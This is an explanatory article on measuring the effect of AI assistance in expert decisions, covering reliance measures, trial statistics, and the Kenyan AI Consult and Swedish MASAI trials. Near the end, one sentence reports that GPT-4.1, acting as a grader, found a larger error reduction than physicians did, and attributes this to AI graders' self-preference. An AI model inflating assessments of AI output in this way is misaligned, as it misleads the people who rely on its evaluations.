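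The direction of the AI's error mattered too. Predictions 20 to 40 points too high increased the radiologists' error by 2.9 points, but predictions too low by the same amount reduced it by 2.7 points. A prediction that is too low can still move a radiologist's estimate in the right direction if that estimate was too high. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental mechanism from these patterns, because the AI's error is related to the right answer and to the radiologist's own opinion.

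Researchers can split the results like this only if they know what the AI would have answered in the unaided cases. This is easy to find out for an image model, which gives the same output whether or not anyone sees it. A chatbot's answer depends on what the physician asks, so its wrong answers may come mostly from physicians who describe the patient badly. Comparing the cases where the chatbot was wrong with all the unaided cases would mix the harm from bad advice with differences between physicians.

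### Agreement is not reliance

The radiologists in the table give the same answer as the AI on 84% of X-rays when they see its answers, but they would have agreed with it on 73% without seeing them. Most of the agreement therefore doesn't show that they rely on the AI. Per 1,000 readings, unaided radiologists match the AI on 726: 663 that both get right and 63 that both get wrong. Seeing the AI's answers adds only 115 agreements.

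The same mistake exaggerates automation bias. When the AI is wrong, assisted radiologists give its wrong answer 62% of the time, but unaided radiologists give that same wrong answer 42% of the time. The AI accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures reliance as the share of disagreements between the expert and the AI in which the final decision follows the AI. Suppose the radiologists answer before seeing the AI's answer, and change theirs only to adopt it. They disagree with the AI on 274 of 1,000 readings and switch to its answer on 115 of those, so their reliance level is 42%.

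### Comparing experts with an ideal user

Researchers often call reliance appropriate if experts accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that experts don't know which advice is right when they decide. If the AI is right in 80% of its disagreements with a radiologist about a certain kind of X-ray, the radiologist should follow it in all of them, even though it will be wrong in 20%. Guo and colleagues propose comparing experts with an ideal user, who has the same information and always makes the choice most likely to be right.

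For example, suppose that the AI struggles with blurred images, and that the 274 disagreements divide as follows:

| X-rays | Disagreements | AI right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Blurred | 74 | 27 | 47 |

The ideal user follows the AI on sharp images and the radiologist's first answer on blurred ones. This gives 160 + 47 correct answers, plus the 663 on which both were right from the start, for a total of 870 out of 1,000. The AI alone gets 850, and the assisted radiologists get 805.

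The radiologists get 805 readings right, 65 fewer than the ideal user's 870. Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall into two parts by imagining a user who follows the AI exactly as often as the real experts do, but on the best-chosen cases. Here, that user would follow the AI on 115 disagreements, all on sharp images, and get 819 readings right. The radiologists lose 51 correct answers (870 − 819) because they follow the AI too rarely, on 42% of disagreements instead of 73%. Guo and colleagues call this the reliance loss. They call the other 14 (819 − 805) the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong X-rays.

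The usual definition could lead to the opposite conclusion, because the radiologists gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one on 30 readings, which looks like over-reliance. Yet making them more sceptical of the AI would probably lower their scores. They would gain more from learning how accurate it is on sharp images. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a measure meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other too.

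The researchers applied the method to three earlier experiments with online participants. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was far better at it than they were. Even someone who made ideal use of the AI would barely have beaten the AI alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI together can outperform either one alone.

In the second, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to trust the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow it more often than an ideal user would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the gap between them and an ideal user came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

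In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between people who saw the AI's prediction from the start and those who answered before seeing it. In the new analysis, people who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

An ideal user calculated from the data can easily be unrealistically good. If every case is unique, the data can't show which kinds of case favour the AI, and the calculated user may pick whichever answer turned out to be right. In the X-ray example, such a user would get 937 readings right instead of 870. The apparent discrimination loss would grow from 14 to 60 correct answers, even though the radiologists could not have known from the X-rays which answer to choose. Guo and colleagues used this optimistic version for their main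 results. They then grouped similar cases to get a more cautious version, and report that their conclusions held.

The method also assumes that the expert chooses between two answers, so it does not apply when a physician uses the AI's suggestion to arrive at a third, as some appear to have done in the sepsis trial.

### Experts who don't use the AI

When use of the AI is optional, comparing experts who used it with those who did not undoes the random assignment. Suppose a trial offers the AI to half of a large group of radiologists, and 60% of those use it. The users would have scored 73% on their own, and the others 78%. If the AI adds 5.5 points for anyone who uses it, the results are:

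| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Offered the AI and used it | 78.5% |
| Offered the AI but didn't use it | 78.0% |
| Everyone offered the AI | 78.3% |
| Not offered the AI | 75.0% |

Users beat non-users by only half a point, because the weaker radiologists chose to use the AI. If the stronger ones had chosen it, the same comparison would have exaggerated the benefit.

An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone who was offered the AI with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. Here it gives an average effect of 3.3 points from making the AI available. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, notes that this is widely recommended as the preferred analysis and that leaving out people who did not follow the protocol can bias the result.

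Researchers can estimate the effect of using the AI without comparing users with non-users. Compliers are the experts who use the AI if the trial offers it and don't otherwise. The effect on them is:

effect among compliers = intention-to-treat effect / difference in use between the arms

In the example, this is 3.3/0.6 = 5.5 points. The formula also works if some of the control arm secretly uses AI. In the earlier example, 4 of the 12 radiologists assigned to work unaided did this, and the measured benefit fell to 3.7 points. If all of the assisted radiologists used the AI, the difference in use between the arms is two-thirds, and dividing the measured benefit by two-thirds recovers the 5.5 points.

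The formula assumes that the offer changes scores only by changing who uses the AI. If the AI arm also gets a useful training course, the estimate will wrongly include the effect of the course. The formula also assumes that nobody avoids the AI because the trial offered it. The result applies only to compliers, and radiologists who declined the AI might gain more or less from it. Dividing by 0.6 also increases the standard error, so the calculation doesn't strengthen the evidence for an effect.

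The same problem arises within a single expert's work. In the sparrow experiment, some participants could correct the features that the AI had detected. They were right on 88% of the photographs where they made a correction and 79% of the others. These two sets of photographs are not comparable, because participants chose where to make corrections and made them far more often where a feature was wrong. In the experiment with emails, accuracy was 82% with a correction and 83% without.

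### Results that are not significant

A result that is not statistically significant may come from an AI that has no effect or from a trial that is too small. Suppose the crossed trial with 24 radiologists measures a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 8.5. It includes zero, but also the true gain of 5.5, so it would be wrong to conclude that the AI did not improve accuracy. An interval from −1 to 1 would also include zero, but it would be good evidence that the effect is small.

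*The virtual reference radiologist* reports a 2023 experiment in which radiologists were right on 181 of 240 imaging studies without AI and 188 with it. The gain of 2.9 percentage points was not significant (p = 0.130). A simple 95% confidence interval from these counts runs from about 5 points worse to 10 points better. The reported p-value implies a narrower interval that still includes a gain of 5.5 points. The unaided session came first, so practice may have contributed to any gain.

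Gains on some cases can cancel out losses on others, so even a precise estimate near zero does not show that experts ignored the AI. Wang and Baiocchi add that a null result may reflect how a tool presents its advice, so the same predictions might help if the tool presented them differently.

A related mistake is to conclude that the AI helps only one group because the gain is significant in that group but not in another. Suppose junior radiologists gain 6 points and senior ones gain 4, each with a standard error of 2.5. The gain is significant for the juniors (p = 0.02) but not for the seniors (p = 0.11). The gains differ by only 2 points, with a standard error of 3.5, so there is almost no evidence that the groups differ. Researchers need to test the difference between the groups directly.

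*Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* describes two radiologists who used an AI to assess lung tumours. The one with 26 years of experience improved significantly. The other, who had 15 years of experience and a higher unaided score, did not. The paper suggests that radiologists who are already good have less to gain. This may be true, but results from two people can't establish it, and a significant result for only one of them does not show that their gains differed.

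Researchers can also make this error when comparing versions of an AI. Bogani and colleagues write that the AI with visible features improved accuracy on the sparrows compared with no support, "whereas label-only support does not". The corrected p-values were 0.016 for the features and 0.512 for the label alone. But when they compared the two versions with each other, the corrected p-value was 1.

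### Do weaker experts gain most?

There is good reason to expect weaker experts to gain more from AI assistance. If experts adopt the AI's answer in half of their disagreements with it, without telling good advice from bad, their accuracy moves halfway towards the AI's. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, a radiologist who scores 65% alone would gain 10 percentage points, and one who scores 85% would gain nothing. However, weaker experts might be worse at recognising bad advice.

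The usual evidence that AI helps weaker experts most is poor because of regression to the mean, which makes experts with unlucky unaided scores appear to improve. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure each radiologist's unaided error and gain from AI, each extra point of unaided error was associated with an extra 0.36 points of gain, and the relationship was highly significant. They then measured unaided error on one set of cases and gain on another, so that luck in the first could not affect the second, and the relationship was no longer significant.

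They also found no significant relationship for any of 15 individual findings, such as a collapsed lung, after correcting for the number of tests. Three were significant before the correction. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant without the correction about 54% of the time. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who gained.

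The analysis shows that a popular kind of evidence is unreliable, but it doesn't rule out that weaker radiologists gain more than others. The relationship between unaided error and gain was still positive, and this AI brought almost no average benefit. A more useful AI might help weaker radiologists more. The better radiologists remained better when they used the AI.

Yu and colleagues report large differences in how much individual radiologists gained from AI. They adjusted each radiologist's effect for random error and split the group at the median. The average error fell by 0.47 points in the upper half and rose by 0.36 points in the lower half. Sorting people by their gains guarantees a gap between the halves, so the tiny p-value for this difference is not informative. The size of the gap is better evidence if the adjustment removed most of the noise.

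Later reviews have not settled the question. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, also from 2026, found that junior doctors with AI were less accurate than senior doctors with AI after adjusting for scan type. This compares the two groups' accuracy with AI, not how much AI improved it. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, the least experienced radiologists improved most, but the overall gain was not significant.

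### What to fix before seeing the results

Researchers who can choose among several scores, subgroups and exclusions after seeing the data will often find something significant by chance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes registering a trial before anyone is assigned to an arm as the minimum good practice. The people overseeing the trial should also approve the protocol before assignment begins, and the detailed statistical plan before the dataset is closed for analysis. Researchers may change either document for good reasons, but should record what they changed, when and why.

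The main outcome needs more than a name. For the invented trial, "diagnostic accuracy" would leave too much open. The plan should say that the outcome is the share of X-rays on which the radiologist's final yes-or-no answer matches the reference standard, averaged over radiologists and compared between conditions. It should also specify:

- how the researchers will treat doubtful X-rays and unfinished readings
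- who counts as assisted if use of the AI is optional
- which subgroups they will compare, and how they will correct for multiple tests
- how they will decide whether the AI was right, especially if it gives a probability or a list of diagnoses

Researchers can run unplanned analyses as long as they label them as unplanned. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, published outcomes often differ from the registered ones, and the changes frequently favour statistically significant results.

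### What published reports leave out

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items on AI to the general CONSORT checklist. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) present it in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. They developed it through surveys of specialists and a meeting at which each item needed 80% of the votes. Reports should state which version of the AI the trial used and whether it changed, what data went in, what came out, and how the output contributed to decisions. They should also state what expertise and training users needed and whether others can get access to the AI. Researchers should analyse the AI's errors or explain why they didn't.

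Trials should report experts' accuracy with and without the AI's help, separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. The checklist does not specifically ask for these four numbers, but a hospital needs them to recalculate the benefit for the AI's error rate there.

Two reviews checked how well published trials follow CONSORT-AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials, mostly of older kinds of AI. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports on generative AI in medicine, published up to April 2026. In both reviews, many trials gave the AI to patients instead of experts.

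| Item | Martindale and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the AI | 20% | 23% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 42% |
| Analysis of the AI's errors | 77% | 36% |
| How the output contributed to decisions | 100% | 51% |
| Handling of poor-quality input | 63% | 0% |

The lower figures for generative AI do not necessarily mean that reporting has got worse. Ko and colleagues counted an item as reported only if the paper answered every part of it, while Martindale and colleagues also counted inapplicable items as reported. All 23 reports on AI for clinicians explained how the output contributed to decisions, and most of the gaps on that item were in trials with patients and other laypeople.

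The median trial in Martindale and colleagues' review complied with 90% of the full CONSORT-AI checklist, but some of the omissions were serious. Only 31% of the trials gave access to the full protocol, without which readers can't easily check whether the researchers changed their plans. Only two of the 52 journals that published the trials required CONSORT-AI, and one recommended it.

Some omissions arise because the checklist predates the widespread use of chatbots. Ko and colleagues point out that it has no item for the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a language model's answers) or for the settings used to generate the answers. Only 27% of the reports included the system prompt. Without it, other researchers may be unable to reproduce the advice the experts received, even if they know which model the trial used.

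## Trials in working practice

In working practice, experts decide real cases under time pressure, their mistakes can hurt someone, and they are usually free to ignore the AI's advice. Deaths and other serious outcomes are rare, and one patient may see several clinicians, some with the AI and some without. These conditions make trials harder to run and interpret, but only trials in working practice can measure whether patients do better.

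Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, has hosted two large studies of the same tool, AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague to ask. Each time an officer finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers have to acknowledge a red signal, but can then continue without changing anything.

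The tool had to give advice early enough for clinicians to use it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes testing a design that checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast, since advice from a slower reasoning model might have come too late.

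### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to use the electronic record with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). They randomised officers instead of patients to prevent carryover from assisted consultations to unaided ones. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

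The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians independently judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which arm the patient was in.

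Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with AI. The main analysis, which adjusted for clinic and officer, gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), meaning lower odds with AI. Because the interval includes 1, the result doesn't establish whether AI reduced or increased treatment failure.

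### How adjustment can reverse the direction

The trial arms were distributed very unevenly across the clinics. The researchers randomised officers in blocks of four, six or eight, and do not mention balancing the arms within each clinic.

| Clinic | Patients without AI | Patients with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 |
| Umoja 1 | 723 | 310 |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 |
| Kawangware | 24 | 329 |
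| The other 12 clinics | 2,921 | 2,876 |

If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman regardless of who is on duty, the raw comparison makes the AI look worse than it is. Suppose treatment without AI fails for 1% of patients at Pipeline and 4% at Zimmerman, and the AI cuts both rates by a fifth. With the real patient numbers, the combined failure rate would be 2.2% without AI and 3.0% with it. The AI would look harmful overall although it helped at both clinics, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic avoids this mistake.

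Adjusting for officers can also shift the result. The raw comparison counts every patient equally, so a few busy officers with many failures can dominate an arm's result. The adjusted model accounts for similarity among each officer's patients and gives busy officers less weight.

The paper does not give failure counts for each clinic and arm, so the uneven split is a likely but undemonstrated explanation for the reversal. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjusted result is still the better estimate, since the raw one mixes the effect of the AI with differences between clinics. As a risk difference, it ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

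### Exclusions and accidental access

Agweyu and colleagues call their main analysis intention to treat, but it covers only 9,347 of the 10,591 eligible patients who consented. These are the patients it leaves out:

| Reason | Patients |
|---|---|
| Saw an officer who had not consented to the trial | 570 |
| Saw officers from both arms | 306 |
| Saw several officers from the same arm | 254 |
| Could not be reached for follow-up | 90 |
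| No matching medical record | 13 |
| Withdrew | 11 |

According to the methods, patients treated by an officer from the other arm stayed in this analysis, but the flow diagram excludes the 306 who saw officers from both arms. Excluding the 570 is probably harmless if their officers were never randomised. Excluding patients who saw several officers is riskier, because whether a patient sees more than one can depend on how the first consultation went. Shift changes explain some of these cases, but the researchers also list follow-up reviews, and a return visit by a patient who is still ill is the kind of failure the trial was designed to count, even if a different officer handles it.

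The analysis included only 196 treatment failures. It excluded the 560 patients who saw several officers, and if treatment failed for 5% of them, that removed another 28 failures. Counting each patient under the arm of the first officer they saw would have been safer. The trial also lost contact with more patients in the AI arm (61, compared with 29), though both numbers are small.

A configuration error gave some officers in the control arm access to AI Consult, which affected 45 consultations. This is about 1% of the control arm, too few to hide a sizeable benefit. The analysis that followed the protocol more strictly included 33 fewer control patients and gave the same odds ratio.

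### Better notes without a clear benefit to patients

Physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations. With AI Consult, the adjusted odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). The notes were also more complete.

These are process measures, which describe what the clinician did, not what happened to the patient. A trial needs far fewer patients to measure them, because every consultation has a diagnosis to judge while only about one in 50 ends in treatment failure. But the physicians could judge only what the officers wrote down, and officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record. Some of the improvement may therefore be better documentation of the same care.

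More specific checks did not show a clear gain. Among patients with a fever, officers made the right decision about antibiotics for 42% with AI and 46% without it, but the trial had only 315 such patients and could have missed a useful improvement. Detection and treatment of high blood pressure did not improve significantly either. In an unplanned analysis, spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run.

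Officers often did not fully follow good advice. The physicians rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians judged the officer's response unjustified in 72%. A trial that forced officers to follow every alert might find a larger effect, but it would not reflect how clinics use the tool.

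A better decision may not change the patient's outcome. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves.

### Planning for a halving of failures

The researchers planned for 9,000 consultations, about 90 for each of 100 officers. This was meant to give 80% power to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, assuming a design effect of 1.5 and 10% loss to follow-up. Agweyu and colleagues write that failures were rarer than anticipated, but the control arm's failure rate was 2.0%, as the plan had assumed. The bigger problem was that the plan also assumed the AI would halve the failure rate, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes.

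If the true odds ratio is 0.77, the width of the confidence interval implies that a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of a significant result. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 32,000 patients and correspondingly more officers.

Hospital admissions and deaths were much rarer, affecting 14 patients with AI and 17 without it. Two independent academics estimated that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial. A simple calculation gives a similar figure of about 120,000 patients to detect a fall of a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.27%, even if patients of the same officer were no more alike than others.

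### Why the earlier study looked more successful

Korom and colleagues reported fewer errors with AI Consult in a study of 39,849 visits to the same network, though the two groups add up to 39,579 visits.

| | Earlier study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians | 106 at 15 clinics | 103 at 16 clinics |
| Random assignment | Half of the clinicians within each clinic | Officers across the network |
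| Encouragement to use the AI | Coaching and personal feedback | No additional incentives |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

The choice of outcome probably explains most of the contrast. The earlier study also asked patients how they were, and 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not significant. The later trial also found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on similar outcomes.

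In the earlier study, the AI prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. This was a 13% reduction, which implies that clinicians without AI made such errors in roughly 55% of visits. Yet treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the later trial, so most of these errors probably did no harm that a two-week follow-up would detect. If the AI also reduced treatment failures by 13%, the odds ratio would be about 0.87, which is well inside the later trial's confidence interval. The trial had only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting an effect of that size.

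Coaching may explain some of the remaining difference. During the earlier study, AI Consult also ran unseen for clinicians in the control group, so Penda could check how often each group finished a visit with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts did only slightly better than those who did not. Penda then appointed peer champions, coached individuals and showed clinicians how they ranked, and those with AI began to resolve many more alerts. A trial could test the effect of coaching by randomising it as well as the AI.

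The control officers in the later trial may also have learned from AI Consult before it began. That trial started four days after the earlier study ended, and some of them had probably just spent weeks using the tool. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the problems it flags. If control officers kept those habits without the AI, the later trial would understate the tool's benefit. Agweyu and colleagues don't say how many control officers had used AI Consult.

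The difference in how the two studies assigned clinicians is a less convincing explanation. Pairing clinicians within clinics should make the groups more alike, but both studies assigned them at random, so neither method biases the results in favour of the AI.

The earlier study's results deserve some caution because OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the 108 physicians who rated a sample of 5,666 visits. But the raters did not know which clinicians had AI, and the later trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, found a similar improvement in the notes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also rated the visits and found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, whereas the physicians found 13%. The self-preference of AI graders, described earlier, might explain the gap.

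### When the AI changes the workflow

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening for 105,934 randomly assigned women. In the control arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other arm, the AI sorted mammograms into those to be read by one radiologist and those to be read by two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

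The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 fell just within the researchers' preset non-inferiority margin of 20%. With AI, radiologists also had 44% less reading to do and screening detected 29% more cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

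Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI arm than in the control arm (80.5% versus 73.8%), while specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity counts interval cancers as missed. The published rates imply about 262 cancers found at screening and 93 interval cancers in the control arm, compared with about 338 and 82 in the AI arm. If the AI had found the extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the number of interval cancers is a better guide to whether women benefit.

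The trial doesn't show how much the AI's advice improved a radiologist's reading, because the AI arm also had fewer second readings. A screening service that uses two readers can still act on the result, since it would adopt the whole workflow. The result is less useful to a hospital where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Such a hospital would need a trial with single reading in both arms.

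### From simulated cases to real ones

Approval for medical use does not guarantee that a tool will improve decisions, even on written cases. Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool for physicians, has had the European Union's CE mark since March 2025. In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues asked 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three published cases of rheumatic disease. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that the leading diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with the tool and 35.0% with conventional resources. The tool alone was also right in 33.3% of cases, so physicians had little to gain by following it more closely.

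Both groups had first answered without help, with an accuracy of 22.2% in the AI group and 23.3% in the control group, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Without the control group, the 11-point rise with Prof. Valmed would have looked like a success. The tool did save time, averaging 94 seconds per case against 206. It may also have misled physicians about how much they knew, since their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, far above their accuracy. But the trial used only three cases, so it provides little evidence about rheumatic diseases in general.

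Several of the same researchers got nearly the opposite result with medical students. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* that students with a language model were more accurate than students with conventional resources, but took longer (505 seconds per case compared with 287). The trials used different tools and participants, so their results don't contradict each other, but one couldn't have been predicted from the other.

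A simulated trial measures only how much an AI improves decisions on written cases. The benefit to patients also depends on how often clinicians use the AI, whether the notes contain what it needs, and how often a wrong decision changes what happens to the patient. Suppose an AI adds 10 correct decisions per 100 written cases. If clinicians use it for 60% of real patients, about the rate Penda achieved with an earlier version that they had to open themselves, the gain falls to 6 per 100. If the notes contain what the AI needs in two-thirds of those cases, it falls to 4. If one wrong decision in 20 changes what happens to the patient, the AI prevents 2 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. All these numbers except the 60% are invented.

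A disappointing result in a simulated trial doesn't rule out a benefit in practice, because clinicians with patients waiting may need reminders that someone concentrating on a single written case does not. Simulation is most useful for questions that would be dangerous or slow to study on patients, such as how experts respond to planted errors.

### Using a trial of an outdated model

The Kenyan trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available by the time its results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their results as a benchmark for their time. Longer trials are more likely to be outdated when they finish. England launched a trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026 that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).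 The software available by the end may be quite different from the software tested.

An old trial can still help predict the effect of a new model if the trial reports results separately for right and wrong advice. In the X-ray example, a new model that is wrong on 5% of X-rays instead of 15% would raise the predicted gain from 5.5 points to 8.5. This assumes that radiologists respond to the new model's advice as they did to the old one's, but the new model's remaining errors might be harder to spot.

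Most of the AI Consult red alerts that physicians reviewed were appropriate, and officers often failed to act on them. A better model might catch problems that GPT-4o missed or explain its alerts more persuasively, but officers would still have to read the alerts and change their plans.

Researchers can partly check whether the old result applies to a newer model without recruiting new patients. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes, the AI's advice and the outcomes for the 2,000 consultations that physicians reviewed. A newer model could process the same notes, and physicians who don't know which model wrote which advice could compare the two sets. If the advice rarely differs in ways that matter, the old result is still a reasonable guide. If it often does, the clinics need a new trial, which could randomly assign officers to the old or new version.
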